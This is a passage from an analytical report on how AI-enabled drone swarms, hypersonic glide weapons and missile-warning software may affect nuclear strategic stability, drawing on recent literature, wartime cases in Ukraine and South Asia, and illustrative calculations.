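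The story includes two command systems reacting to each other, which a study of the uncrewed vessel would probably miss. But Johnson decides how the story ends, so it can't show how likely that ending is. He concludes that AI is destabilising in all three of his approaches, which suggests that his verdict depends less on how he divides the field than on his premises. In the article on deterrence, he concedes that the discussion is largely theoretical and speculative.

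The choice of method matters more for software that classifies missile warnings, because a list of weapons would leave it out. Johnson discusses China's early-warning system, but only as something that might detect an American hypersonic missile. A false alarm happens when there is no missile, so an analyst who starts with the missile may never consider false alarms. In Schelling's model, a study of weapons alone would cover *h*, the advantage of surprise, but could miss much of *P*, the chance of an unreasoned attack.

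A study of warning software can use measurements of the software's errors. Suppose a country's sensors pick up 1,000 events a year that look a little like a missile attack, such as fires or sunlight reflecting off clouds. If the software mistakes one in 10,000 of them for an attack, it will produce a false alarm about once every ten years. Officers can estimate this rate in peacetime, when every alarm is false. They can't estimate as accurately how often the software would miss a real attack, and a crisis may produce signals unlike any it has processed before.

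Dividing the field by function has drawbacks too. Warning has no single range or speed to measure, because it involves satellites, radars, computers and people, and each country arranges them differently. Dividing by function also spreads the analysis of a single weapon across several studies. To destroy a mobile launcher with a hypersonic missile, a country has to find the launcher, decide to fire and hit it before the other side reacts. Separate studies of surveillance, command and warning would each cover only part of that attack.

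Even an analyst of warning software has to know about weapons. A false alarm is more dangerous if officers have ten minutes to check it than if they have thirty, and that time depends on which missiles the other side has and where it keeps them.

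## Case studies of autonomous swarms

Swarms are a useful test of the single-weapon approach because both sides in Ukraine use drones every day and companies have begun to link them with software. But many so-called swarms are just large numbers of drones that are not linked in this way.

### What makes a swarm

In a swarm, the vehicles share sensor data, divide tasks among themselves, and adjust when some of them crash or run out of power, without a central controller having to tell each one what to do. Ten pilots flying ten drones don't make a swarm, even if they attack the same airfield at the same moment.

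Dividing the tasks makes a big difference. Suppose ten drones attack ten parked aircraft, and each drone destroys whichever aircraft it dives at. If every drone picks an aircraft at random, several will pick the same one, and the chance that a particular aircraft escapes all ten is:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

If the drones agree on which one attacks each aircraft, no aircraft survive. Without that agreement, three or four survive on average, and the attacker would need 29 drones to bring the expected number of survivors below one half.

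The drones can divide targets among themselves through a kind of auction. Each one works out how well placed it is to attack each target, given its distance, battery and payload, and broadcasts the result as a bid. The best bidder takes the target and the others bid for the rest. If a drone stops transmitting, the others bid for its target. The enemy therefore has no single control station to destroy, but it can still jam the radio links between the drones or use their signals to find them.

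As early as October 2016, the Pentagon demonstrated 103 small Perdix drones that could make collective decisions and close up their formation when some dropped out. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), Altmann and Sauer took Perdix as a sign that future swarms could be cheap and disposable.

### How autonomous swarms are in 2026

The systems now in combat leave the main decision to a person. Fink and Westlake (2026), who develop such systems, describe in *NATO Drones* a Ukrainian command centre where software identifies the drone best placed to continue a mission, and an operator confirms the target and decides whether to attack. Software from one company, Swarmer, has supported more than 100,000 combat missions in Ukraine since April 2024, but that total doesn't show how many drones flew on each mission or how autonomous they were.

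Trials have gone further, though "autonomous" can mean very different things. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026) describes a demonstration by the company Auterion in which an operator in Maryland picked a spot on a camera image of a tank for each of five drones, then pressed a button. The drones flew the last 200 metres by themselves and hit the tank with chalk bombs. They were autonomous in their final approach, but a person had chosen the target.

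Shield AI tested software in Oklahoma that gave drones more autonomy. Its V-BAT drone flew high as a radio relay for faster attack drones from another manufacturer. The company says the software changed the drones' routes and reassigned their targets in flight without human help (InternetUA, *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою*, 2026). Amir reports in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026) that a Swedish drone has also picked a target and bombed it, but it relied on a map that a person had drawn.

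Swarms are also getting larger. *Рои автономных дронов с ИИ способны в ближайшее время стать массовым оружием* (Карпенко, 2026), a Russian state media summary of an article in The Times, reports that at least six European companies have tested systems in which one person controls 18 drones. American contractors have demonstrated networks of more than 100 drones, and the Pentagon is working on a "swarm of swarms" with up to 500.

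These cases are tests. Coordinated drones are already used in combat, but there is no good public evidence that a large swarm has chosen its own targets in a war.

### Four ways a swarm could threaten retaliation

Johnson describes four jobs that swarms might do in a conflict between nuclear powers. Each could make a government fear that it will soon lose its ability to retaliate.

The most obvious job for an autonomous swarm is finding truck-mounted missiles. When one drone spots a possible launcher, others can look from different angles while the rest keep searching. If the launcher drives out of one drone's view, another may pick it up. With dozens of enemy drones over their missile bases, the target country's leaders may not wait to find out whether a weapon is on its way. They might scatter the launchers, let local commanders decide when to fire, or even launch first.

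A swarm could also help missiles and bombers reach their targets by tracking the targets or making the attack harder to stop. Small drones can't keep up with a ballistic missile, so they would have to be in place beforehand. Such a swarm would worry a country that relies on defences to protect its launchers, but it might reassure a country with few missiles, because getting through enemy defences is one of the hurdles that Wohlstetter said a retaliatory force has to clear.

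In Johnson's third scenario, swarms attack air defences and warning radars with explosives, jammers or cyberweapons to clear the way for a disarming strike. Inadvertent escalation seems especially likely here, because air forces often begin a conventional campaign by attacking air defences, and the same radars may also provide warning of nuclear missiles. The drones needn't be powerful, since a few hundred grams of explosive might damage the antennas, sensors and air intakes that Altmann and Sauer mention as possible targets, even if it left the bunker below intact.

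The fourth job is hunting submarines, or protecting them, with uncrewed vessels and aircraft. Johnson gives the example of American underwater drones that look only for Chinese attack submarines, which don't carry nuclear missiles. China has fewer missile submarines than the United States or Russia, and its commanders might fear that the drones would find these too. Johnson accepts that testing this idea would require a better understanding of Chinese thinking.

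The four jobs differ greatly in difficulty. Ukraine has already used drones against a Russian early-warning radar, but a disarming strike would require finding and destroying nearly every launcher or submarine at about the same time.

### When two swarms meet

All of Johnson's pathways involve a government becoming frightened, but Altmann and Sauer describe one that may unfold too quickly for that to happen.

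In one hypothetical case, two hostile fleets in a crisis each have a drone swarm. Whichever swarm attacks first may destroy the other, so both sides program their drones to react to signs of attack within a fraction of a second. One swarm misidentifies a glint of sunlight as a rocket flame and fires. The other fires back, and the battle is under way before an officer has read the first alert. The two sides can't test for this because neither can run its software against the other's.

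Altmann and Sauer take their evidence from commerce. In April 2011, the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon reached $23.7 million within weeks because two sellers' pricing programs kept responding to each other. If each round of responses raised a price by 27 per cent, for example, the price would be about a thousand times higher after 29 rounds. That increase would take a month for programs that respond once a day, but about 15 seconds for machines that respond twice a second.

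They also cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped cause a sudden collapse in American share prices. Circuit breakers stopped the trading. A stock exchange has an authority that can impose such rules on everyone, but two rival states have no such authority over them.

These examples show that programs can interact in ways nobody intended, but they are weaker evidence about nuclear war. A price can keep rising, but a swarm runs out of drones, and after 15 seconds people would have to decide what to do next. They might be in a conventional war that neither side chose, with each side believing that the other started it. That would be dangerous, but escalation to nuclear war would still require human decisions, unless somebody had automated those decisions too.

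Altmann and Sauer also think swarms would encourage deliberate attacks, because they are cheap, put no soldiers at risk and are hard to defend against. They accept that none of these features is decisive by itself, and that the runaway exchange requires both sides to have swarms. In Schelling's model, the accidental battle raises *P*, the chance of an unreasoned attack, and the temptation to attack first raises *h*, the advantage of surprise.

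They also expect an arms race, since rivals can copy or steal software far more easily than they can build nuclear weapons. They consider an agreement to keep swarms apart and forbid them to attack nuclear weapons, but doubt that states would give up so much military capability. They prefer a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without human control. To make the ban verifiable, each weapon would carry a secure recorder of its sensor data and the operator's commands, which inspectors could examine after a suspected violation.

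### Which technical objections still hold

Sceptics have long argued that swarms lack the range, power and communications to threaten nuclear forces. By late 2026 some of these objections have weakened, mostly for aerial drones.

Distance no longer protects a fixed base from small drones. In 2025 Ukraine attacked Belaya, an air base in Siberia more than 4,000 kilometres away, by launching small drones from trucks near the base. Altmann and Sauer pointed out in 2017 that a "mothership" could carry small drones close to their target. But Ukraine knew where the base was, whereas drones hunting for mobile launchers have to keep searching after they arrive.

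Watching a place continuously takes power. Even with no travel time, a drone that can fly for half an hour needs 48 flights to watch one road junction for a day, while one that can fly for ten hours needs three. Larger drones such as the V-BAT can circle for hours, but they are easier to see and cost more to replace.

Communication in the air has improved, as the Oklahoma relay and the Ukrainian missions under heavy jamming show. Hunting launchers is still harder than hitting a tank, because the swarm has to report what it finds to a missile unit that may be far away. Drones that keep radio silence to avoid detection can't send those reports. Fink and Westlake add that people have little chance to correct bad intelligence once drones lose contact over enemy territory, and that autonomy may only hasten the consequences.

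Most of the old objections still apply under water. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so underwater drones usually communicate by sound, which takes about ten seconds to travel 15 kilometres and can carry only a small amount of data.

### Could the oceans become transparent?

Missile submarines are often the most secure part of a nuclear force, so the dispute over whether drones could find them matters more than any other in this field. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists a "transparent ocean" among the breakthroughs that advanced AI might bring, which is a claim about future inventions rather than existing sensors. Horowitz has doubts about tracking submarines, partly because of the number of sensors a navy would need.

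An illustrative calculation shows why the number is so large. Suppose a sensor can detect a quiet submarine up to 5 kilometres away, so that it covers about 79 square kilometres. To cover a patrol area of one million square kilometres, a navy would need:

1,000,000 ÷ 79 ≈ 12,700 sensors

If each sensor covers a width of 10 kilometres, with no gaps or overlaps, a line across a strait 300 kilometres wide would need only 30 sensors. Such sensors are therefore a much greater worry for a country whose submarines have to pass through narrow waters than for one whose submarines sail straight into deep ocean.

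Better software could pick out fainter sounds from the noise. If that doubled the detection range, each sensor would cover four times the area, and about 3,200 sensors would be enough.

A searcher may not need full coverage either. Johnson quotes John Gower, a retired British rear admiral, who thought a fairly even spread of sensors might allow a workable search of the open ocean. (Horowitz also cites Gower, but on how many sensors it would take.) Suppose the sensors cover a tenth of the area and the submarine's position relative to them changes every day. The chance of detecting it at least once in a week is:

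1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52

A navy that thought its submarines were undetectable would find that alarming. But after detecting a submarine, an attacker would still have to follow it. Even at a slow speed, it could be 200 kilometres away a day later, and Johnson considers it implausible that current long-range drones, which are slow, could trail one. An attacker who wants to prevent retaliation would have to know where all the submarines are at once.

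In 2020, some of the experts Johnson cites thought a reliable system was at least a decade away, while others were more optimistic. The sceptics still have the better case for the open ocean, but their case is weaker for straits and the approaches to ports.

### Ukrainian attacks on Russian bombers

Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, is the best-known drone attack on nuclear-capable forces. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said it used 117 drones, each with its own operator. By the definition above, this wasn't a swarm. Ukraine's security service said that when some drones lost their signal, software flew them along a planned route to their targets. AI therefore helped, but mostly as a backup for individual pilots.

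The attack destroyed seven Tu-95MS bombers, four at Olenya in the Arctic and three at Belaya, and damaged another, according to The Insider's *Less than half of Russia’s prewar fleet of Tu-95MS strategic bombers* (2026). Satellite images confirmed the loss of 15 aircraft of all types, while Ukraine claimed to have hit 41.

Russia moved nearly all its working Tu-95MS bombers to Ukrainka, a base in the Far East about 6,000 kilometres from the Ukrainian border. By 19 October 2026, only 24 of the 55 that Russia had before the full-scale invasion were operational. Drones can explain only part of this decline. Ukrainian attacks had destroyed nine bombers and damaged two, one had crashed in training, and the other 19 were inactive or withdrawn.

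The move may have made the bombers more vulnerable to a nuclear attack, because 22 of the 24 operational aircraft were at Ukrainka, where a single nuclear missile could destroy most of them. Russia could scatter them again in a crisis, and it relies far more on its nuclear missiles than on its bombers. Even so, protecting a force from drones and protecting it from a nuclear first strike can require opposite measures.

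Russia is still using its bombers. A Russian raid on 8 September needed only six of them (Axe, 2026, *Russia just accidentally crashed its first Tu-95 bomber in 11 years*). The Ukrainian air force spokesman told an interviewer that relocated bombers can return to European Russia within half a day (UNITED24 Media, *Ukraine’s Strikes Put Russia’s Strategic Bomber Fleet on the Run*).

Ukraine destroyed two more Tu-95MS bombers at the Engels-2 base in July and August 2026, but neither had propellers, so the losses did little to reduce Russia's usable force. *Ukrajina polako sakati nezamjenjive ruske bombardere, poznati analitičar* (Vidović, 2026) reports a drone hit on a Tu-95 there and cites an expert who blames air defences stretched across the country rather than a particular weakness at the base.

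In November Ukraine said it had hit two Su-34s and three MiG-31s, which carry the Kinzhal missile, at Savasleyka, about 420 miles from the border. Cole's *Map Shows Long Range Ukraine Strike That Damaged Five Jets* notes that Ukraine didn't name the weapon and that Russian bloggers guessed it was either cruise missiles or jet-powered drones, so the case may not belong in a study of drones. But it shows a cheap countermeasure, since Russia had painted fake MiG-31s on the tarmac and piled tyres on the real ones.

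### Drones between two nuclear powers

The May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan is in one way a better test than the war in Ukraine, because both sides had nuclear weapons. India said Pakistan sent 300 to 400 drones towards 36 places in one night. Pakistan said it shot down dozens of Indian drones, including Israeli-made Harops, which home in on radar. Both governments' figures are hard to check, and there is no public evidence that the drones coordinated as swarms.

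India said it had knocked out an air-defence system at Lahore. Both countries were soon striking each other's air bases, so the drones didn't keep the conflict small. Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons, but the defence minister then said no meeting had taken place. The two sides agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May, four days after the fighting began.

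### What the lack of nuclear escalation shows

None of these attacks led to nuclear war, but that is only weak evidence that such attacks are safe.

The Insider's list gives four dates on which Ukraine destroyed or damaged Tu-95MS bombers, starting in December 2022. Suppose each attack had the same independent chance of provoking a nuclear response. The chance of seeing no response to any of the four would be:

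- 6 per cent, if each attack had a 50 per cent chance of provoking one
- 66 per cent, if each had a 10 per cent chance
- 96 per cent, if each had a 1 per cent chance

Four attacks without a nuclear response make a 50 per cent risk per attack hard to believe, but they can't rule out a 10 per cent risk, which would be terrifying. The attacks also aren't a random sample, because Ukraine presumably avoided targets it thought would provoke a nuclear response.

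These attacks also leave the main arguments of Johnson and of Altmann and Sauer mostly untested. Ukraine couldn't have disarmed Russia, nobody used a large autonomous swarm to hunt mobile launchers or missile submarines, and no two such swarms faced each other in a crisis. The attacks do show that a nuclear power can lose some of its bombers to drones and respond by moving the rest.

### How swarms might make war less likely

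Swarms can defend as well as attack. Johnson suggests that they might intercept incoming missiles or act as decoys to throw them off course. Whether this is stabilising depends on what they protect. A swarm around a missile base makes a disarming strike harder and so less tempting. A swarm that defends a whole country could have the opposite effect, because after striking first, the country would have to stop only the few missiles its enemy had left. Altmann and Sauer note that Russia was reportedly alarmed when Americans suggested using stealthy drones for missile defence.

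Small drones probably can't stop a nuclear warhead arriving at several kilometres per second, but they might well stop other drones. After Operation Spiderweb, using them to protect parked bombers from quadcopters launched from trucks seems more urgent than using them for missile defence.

Drones could calm a crisis if they showed that a rival was not preparing its missiles for launch. But the rival may suspect that the drones are being used to choose targets, as it may with software that finds missile launchers. It is less provocative for a country to use drones to watch its own territory, for example by patrolling the roads around its bases or checking whether anything is following its submarines out of port.

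No crew dies when a drone is lost, which may make it easier for a government to hold back from retaliating. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing about 150 people would be disproportionate. Researchers have since studied such reactions in wargames and experiments.

Altmann and Sauer worry that leaders who don't have to fear for their pilots may send aircraft to places where they wouldn't have risked a crew. Drones could therefore make incidents more frequent, even if each one is less likely to escalate. If drones halved the chance that an incident would escalate but tripled the number of incidents, the overall risk of escalation would rise by half.

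## Case studies of hypersonic weapons

A hypersonic missile, unlike a swarm, can work without modern AI, so it is a harder test of whether analysts can separate AI's effects from those the weapon would have anyway.

### How hypersonic weapons fly

Hypersonic speeds start at Mach 5, about a mile per second. Warheads on long-range ballistic missiles have flown much faster than that since the 1950s. A ballistic missile burns its engines for a few minutes and then coasts through space in an arc. Tracking part of the arc is enough to predict roughly where the missile will land.

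In *Hypersonic Weapons*, a report for the US Congress, Sayler (2024) describes two kinds of weapon. A boost-glide vehicle is launched on a rocket, like a ballistic warhead, but then glides through the upper atmosphere and can turn on the way. A hypersonic cruise missile is powered by a scramjet, an engine that burns fuel in air flowing through it faster than sound. Most of the argument about stability concerns boost-glide vehicles.

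A hypersonic glider arrives in minutes, while an aircraft or ordinary cruise missile would take hours. But the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that it is no faster than a ballistic warhead. The glider is harder to stop because its path is unpredictable. It also flies low, so the curve of the Earth hides it from ground radar until late in its flight.

### Three ambiguities in one launch

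Johnson imagines China's warning system detecting an American hypersonic missile. The United States might, for example, be at war with North Korea and fire a glider at a command post there. Chinese officers would see the launch but would not know whether the glider would turn towards North Korea, China or Russia's Far East, a problem Johnson calls destination ambiguity. If China put its nuclear forces on alert as a precaution, Washington might see this as a threat, although it never meant to involve China.

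Suppose the war is over Taiwan and the glider is clearly heading for China. Its target could be an air-defence radar, a conventional missile base or a group of nuclear launchers. This is target ambiguity, and entanglement makes it worse because the radar may also warn of nuclear attacks. In *Escalation Through Entanglement*, Acton (2018) warned that non-nuclear weapons could increasingly threaten such dual-use systems, even far from the fighting.

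China would have some reason to fear for its missile launchers. In 2019 General John Hyten, who then commanded American nuclear forces, told the Senate that hypersonic weapons could strike "distant, defended, and/or time-critical threats". Sayler gives truck-mounted missiles as an example of such threats. Chinese leaders who thought their launchers were the target would feel the same pressure to act early as leaders with enemy drones over their missile bases.

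The last uncertainty is whether an incoming weapon carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead. The United States is not known to be developing nuclear-armed gliders, but Chinese leaders would have only minutes to decide whether to believe that. Johnson thinks Chinese hypersonic weapons will probably be able to carry either kind of warhead, which would give American officers even more reason to worry. A government that mistook a conventional warhead for a nuclear one might answer with nuclear weapons.

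The scenario leaves out a good reason for China's leaders to wait. An American hypersonic battery has eight missiles when fully loaded, according to Judson (2025), in *US Army's first hypersonic battery to be fully equipped by December*. Eight missiles can't destroy China's nuclear arsenal, so China's leaders could let them land and still retaliate. They would have less reason to wait if they thought the missiles were aimed at them, or at the command centres that would order the retaliation.

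Warhead ambiguity can also lead to escalation before a missile is launched. In a 2020 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Acton concluded that the risk of escalation is probably greater before launch than after it. Acton gives an example in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*. In a war with the United States, China deploys DF-26 missiles with conventional warheads, but American intelligence mistakes them for the nuclear version, so Washington wrongly believes China has escalated. The DF-26 is a ballistic missile, so this danger can arise without a glider or AI.

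### What AI might add

Johnson expects AI to help with guidance, flight planning, tracking targets and warning the defender.

He writes that several countries are developing machine-learning guidance systems because gliders fly too fast for a person to steer. Chinese researchers hope neural networks will be able to control a glider through the heat and rapidly changing conditions of its final dive. But people don't steer ballistic missiles either, and a conventional autopilot can fly a missile using equations that engineers wrote in advance. AI might fly it more accurately, which would matter most for a conventional warhead, because it has to land much closer than a nuclear one to destroy a launcher.

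Software could plan a flight route within minutes for a person to approve. It could also correct the route if the weather was unexpected or the target moved. Johnson presents both as possibilities, not as things existing missiles do.

The case for AI is strongest in tracking. A fast missile is of little use against a mobile launcher unless the attacker knows where the launcher is. Johnson cites Acton's argument that hypersonic weapons depend on "enabling capabilities", such as reconnaissance, command systems and ways to check whether a strike worked. In 2020 these lagged behind the missiles. Acton also argued in an earlier Carnegie Endowment paper that the requirements depend on the mission. Some missions require the weapon to hit soon after the decision to strike, while others require that the enemy get little warning.

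An illustrative calculation separates the software's contribution from the missile's. Suppose analysts take 30 minutes to spot a launcher, confirm what it is and order a strike, and the missile flies for 20 minutes. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be 33 kilometres away when the missile arrives. If software cuts the 30 minutes to 5, the distance falls to about 17 kilometres. This reduction comes from AI, but it would be just as large for a ballistic missile with the same flight time. The launcher can still travel 13 kilometres while the missile is in the air, so the attacker has to track it, perhaps with a drone swarm, and send updates to the missile.

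AI could also help the defender detect an attack sooner, which Johnson calls a mixed blessing for China. Chinese leaders might feel more confident that their forces would survive, but they would also learn of the missile when its target was least certain. More time to check is usually good, but it might not be if China adopted a policy of launching its own missiles while under attack, because an early alarm would then start a decision about nuclear retaliation.

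### Testing the claims about speed and stealth

Many fears about hypersonic weapons are based on the assumptions that they arrive sooner than existing missiles and evade warning systems. Tracy and Wright (2021) tested both assumptions with a computer simulation in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*. They based their simulated one-tonne glider on the HTV-2, an experimental American vehicle, and compared it with ballistic missiles that used the same rocket and carried the same weight.

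The glider's main problem is drag. An aircraft's lift-to-drag ratio measures how much drag it suffers for the lift that keeps it up, and Acton (2015), in *Hypersonic Boost-Glide Weapons*, had estimated the HTV-2's ratio at 2.6 from flight-test data. In near-level flight, a simplified version of the physics gives:

deceleration ≈ (*g* − *v*² ÷ *r*) ÷ 2.6

Here *g* is gravity, *v* is the glider's speed and *r* is its distance from the centre of the Earth. The term *v*² ÷ *r* is there because something moving fast enough around a curved planet needs less lift to stay up. This gives:

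- at 6 kilometres per second, (9.7 − 5.6) ÷ 2.6 ≈ 1.6 metres per second lost every second
- at 3 kilometres per second, (9.7 − 1.4) ÷ 2.6 ≈ 3.2 metres per second lost every second

The glider decelerates faster as it slows. In the full simulation, a glider that started at 6 kilometres per second had lost half its speed after 6,000 kilometres. It had already slowed from 7.1 to 6.1 kilometres per second while pulling out of its dive into the atmosphere.

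A ballistic missile avoids nearly all of this drag but usually takes a longer path, because it climbs more than 1,000 kilometres above the Earth. Tracy and Wright found that the glider was modestly faster than a missile on that standard arc but slower than one on a depressed trajectory, which is flatter and lower. A country that wants the shortest possible intercontinental flight time would therefore do better with a ballistic missile.

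Satellites could also detect the glider. They would see its rocket, as with any large missile, and the glider's surface would then heat up to well over 1,000°C and give off infrared light. Tracy and Wright compared this light with the sensitivity of American warning satellites. The older type, which dates from the 1970s, could see the glider for the first 19 minutes of its glide, or about three-quarters of its maximum range. A newer type could see it for almost the whole glide. After the newer satellites lost sight of it, the glider could fly at most about 400 kilometres further or turn 200 kilometres to the side, so its possible targets would lie within an area about the size of Pennsylvania.

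That would usually identify the destination country, but an area that size can contain an air base, a radar and several nuclear launchers. By this calculation, good satellites would remove much of the destination ambiguity but leave the other two.

Michael Griffin, then the Pentagon's head of research, said gliders were 10 to 20 times dimmer than what American satellites normally track. That could be true without contradicting Tracy and Wright, because rocket plumes are so bright that something much dimmer may still be detectable. But guiding an interceptor takes more precise data than giving a warning does.

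The simulation has important limits. Breaking Defense (2021) asked whether the HTV-2, which last flew in 2011, represents newer gliders well, and Tracy and Wright accept that better designs would change the results significantly. By the formula above, a glider with twice the lift-to-drag ratio would lose speed half as quickly. Tracy and Wright also had to assume the newer satellites' sensitivity, because little about it is public. In Johnson's scenario the satellites that matter are China's, but Tracy and Wright wrote only that China was reportedly developing such a system with Russian help.

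### Comparison with ballistic missiles

The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Hypersonic Weapons and Alternatives*, published in January 2023, examined what the United States would gain by buying hypersonic missiles instead of ballistic missiles of the same range whose warheads could manoeuvre near the target. Buying 300 hypersonic missiles and maintaining them for 20 years would cost $17.9 billion, about a third more than the $13.4 billion for the same number of ballistic missiles. Hypersonic missiles cost more partly because they have to withstand temperatures of up to 3,000°F (about 1,650°C).

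Despite that cost, the hypersonic missiles probably wouldn't be more likely to reach their targets. Their main advantage is that they fly below long-range defences, which intercept warheads in space, but no potential American adversary had effective defences of that kind in 2023. The office concluded that hypersonic missiles would mainly be useful against threats that were both heavily defended and extremely urgent.

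These conclusions apply to the United States. Russia and China have more reason to want gliders, because the United States has long-range missile defences.

Gliding doesn't guarantee that a weapon will get past short-range defences, though. In a later paper, Wright and Tracy found that gliders seem to need to keep up their speed to evade these defences. This creates a difficult trade-off between speed and turning, because a glider slows down every time it turns.

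### Deployment and combat

By late 2026 Russia, China and the United States all had gliders in service. Russia activated its first two Avangard missiles, which carry nuclear-armed gliders, in December 2019. China has deployed the DF-17, which carries a glider about 1,500 to 2,000 kilometres. The general in charge of US Army munitions said in November 2026 that the first battery of the much-delayed Dark Eagle was "fully fielded", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The missile has a range of more than 1,700 miles, or about 2,700 kilometres, according to Forces News' *Much-delayed Dark Eagle hypersonic long-range missile ready to go, says US General*.

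The missiles that Russia calls hypersonic and has fired at Ukraine are a poor guide to how these gliders would perform. There are doubts about the Kinzhal, and Ukraine's military intelligence agency now says that the Tsirkon (or Zircon) isn't a hypersonic cruise missile either. Rushton (2026), in *Ukraine's military intelligence reveals capabilities of Russian Zircon missiles*, reports that the agency found it burns solid fuel and follows a quasi-ballistic path, roughly an arc. Its highest recorded speed was Mach 6.8, against Moscow's claim of Mach 9, according to Thomas (2026), in *Russia promised a scramjet superweapon. Ukraine says Zircon runs on solid fuel*. Although Ukraine has a motive to belittle the missile, it can examine wreckage.

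The interception figures are confusing too. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026) relays a count of 26 interceptions between September and late November. Over 83 days, researchers estimated, Russia had fired 248 ballistic and 83 "hypersonic" missiles. That is a success rate of:

26 ÷ (248 + 83) ≈ 8 per cent

This is far below the rates of a quarter and a third that Tracy reported for the Kinzhal and the Tsirkon. A shortage of interceptors is a better explanation for the difference than the missiles having become much harder to hit. President Zelensky said that Ukraine was receiving about 12 Patriot missiles a month (Taradiuk, 2026, *Ukraine receives 12 Patriot missiles per month from US, Zelensky says*). At that rate, Ukraine would have received about 33 over the same 83 days, enough to stop only 10 per cent of the missiles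 even if every interceptor had hit.

Ukraine did much better when it had interceptors in the right place. Zelensky said that it stopped 60 per cent of the ballistic missiles in one attack on Kyiv (Militarnyi, *Zelensky*, 2026). The official totals are also inconsistent. The count of 26 includes eight interceptions in September, but the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (2026) lists eight Tsirkons and another eight ballistic missiles for that month.

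There is less evidence from the Middle East. The Houthis in Yemen said they fired a hypersonic missile at Israel in September 2024, and Iran said it used its Fattah-1 against Israel in June 2025. Western analysts mostly regard these as ballistic missiles with some ability to manoeuvre. In April 2026 American officers asked to send Dark Eagle to the region for possible use against Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Why the US Is Playing Catch-Up on Hypersonic Weapons* (2026).

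The label matters because people use these wars as evidence about hypersonic weapons in general. Cases in which a Patriot hit a missile on a roughly ballistic path, or never launched, don't show whether it could hit a DF-17.

### Could gliders make a weaker country more secure?

A retaliatory force has to get through the enemy's defences, and gliders may help with that. Russia presents the Avangard as a retaliatory weapon, and President Putin has said it was a response to America's 2002 withdrawal from the treaty that limited missile defences. Some analysts think China has similar motives. If Chinese leaders trust their gliders to get through, they have less reason to launch early in a crisis.

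The argument is sound but covers only part of the problem. If 20 of a country's missiles survive a first strike and American defences would stop 15 of them, gliders that evade the defences would raise the number arriving from 5 to 20. But if none of the missiles survive, gliders add nothing. A country that fears losing its launchers needs to hide them better or build more.

The argument is also weaker for Russia than for China. The rocket that carries one Avangard glider could carry six ordinary warheads. Even if the glider always gets through, using it would deliver more warheads only if American defences could stop more than five out of six ordinary ones. They can't do that against an arsenal of Russia's size, and the United States says it relies on deterrence rather than defences against Russian long-range missiles. Russia may have built the Avangard in case those defences improve. China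 has fewer warheads, so the same defences are a bigger worry for it.

The Congressional Research Service also notes that some American analysts think Russia could use the Avangard in a first strike, to hit critical targets quickly. Tracy and Wright's results suggest that a ballistic missile on a depressed trajectory would be quicker. China's reported test of a glider released from orbit raises a similar suspicion about a first strike. Such a weapon could approach over the South Pole and evade the American warning systems that watch for threats over the North Pole. Satellites could still detect the launch, but the United States would have less warning, whether China was retaliating or striking first.

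The argument that hypersonic weapons are stabilising is much weaker for accurate conventional gliders that can reach an opponent's launchers and command centres. If both sides have them, each may think it has to strike first.

Acton has argued that existing short-range defences could plausibly be adapted to stop hypersonic missiles, though only over small areas. Protecting the whole United States this way would be unaffordable, but a small area could contain a missile base, and defending a base makes a first strike less tempting.

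### How much of the effect belongs to AI

The three ambiguities in Johnson's scenario would remain without machine learning. Destination ambiguity comes from the glider's ability to turn. Target and warhead ambiguity come from entangled forces and from governments' decisions about which warheads to deploy. A ballistic missile can also cause these two ambiguities.

Suppose engineers kept the AI but replaced the glider with one of the manoeuvrable ballistic missiles that the Congressional Budget Office studied. The software would still find launchers sooner and the missile would arrive at about the same time, so most of what AI adds would remain.

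Johnson's case study gives good reasons to worry about hypersonic missiles and about AI that finds targets, but little evidence that combining them is especially dangerous. The combination would matter more if AI made conventionally armed gliders accurate enough to hit moving launchers. To find out whether it does, analysts would need test results for the same glider with a learned control system and with an ordinary autopilot, and governments are unlikely to publish those.

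The missiles may also affect how governments use AI. Sayler cites analysts who think command systems may need some autonomy to keep up with hypersonic weapons. If a government automated its defences for that reason and the software made a mistake, both the missile and the AI would be part of the cause. But ballistic missiles have put leaders under similar time pressure for decades. An analyst who blames hypersonic weapons for the automation would need to show that they shortened the warning time in that case, for example because the attacker had no comparable ballistic missiles nearby.

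## Calculations of whether nuclear forces would survive an attack

Fast missiles and software that finds launchers are more dangerous together than separately, and a short calculation can show by how much. To get from such technical claims to a measure of stability, modellers estimate the attacker's chance of destroying each weapon, then how many weapons would survive, how much damage the survivors could do in retaliation, and finally how much either government would gain by striking first. Each step adds assumptions, so the estimate of the gain from striking first is much less certain than the estimate of the chance of destroying each weapon.

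### The search area around a moving launcher

Suppose a drone spots a launcher and then loses sight of it. The launcher could be anywhere in a circle with area:

*A* = π(*vt*)²

Here *v* is the launcher's speed and *t* is the time since the sighting. At an assumed 40 kilometres an hour, a launcher could be up to 20 kilometres away after 30 minutes, so the circle covers about 1,260 square kilometres. After 5 minutes it covers about 35 square kilometres. Cutting the delay to a sixth cuts the area to a thirty-sixth, because the area is proportional to the square of the time.

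Including a 20-minute missile flight makes the software's contribution look smaller. The software cuts the total delay from 50 minutes to 25, and the area shrinks only fourfold, from about 3,490 square kilometres to 870. If the flight also takes only 5 minutes, the area falls to about 140 square kilometres, a 25th of the original. The faster missile without the software would only halve the original area.

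Launchers also need roads or firm ground. On a single straight road, the length of road to search grows in proportion to the time rather than its square, so cutting the time from 30 minutes to 5 would shorten the search only sixfold.

### An invented attack on 100 launchers

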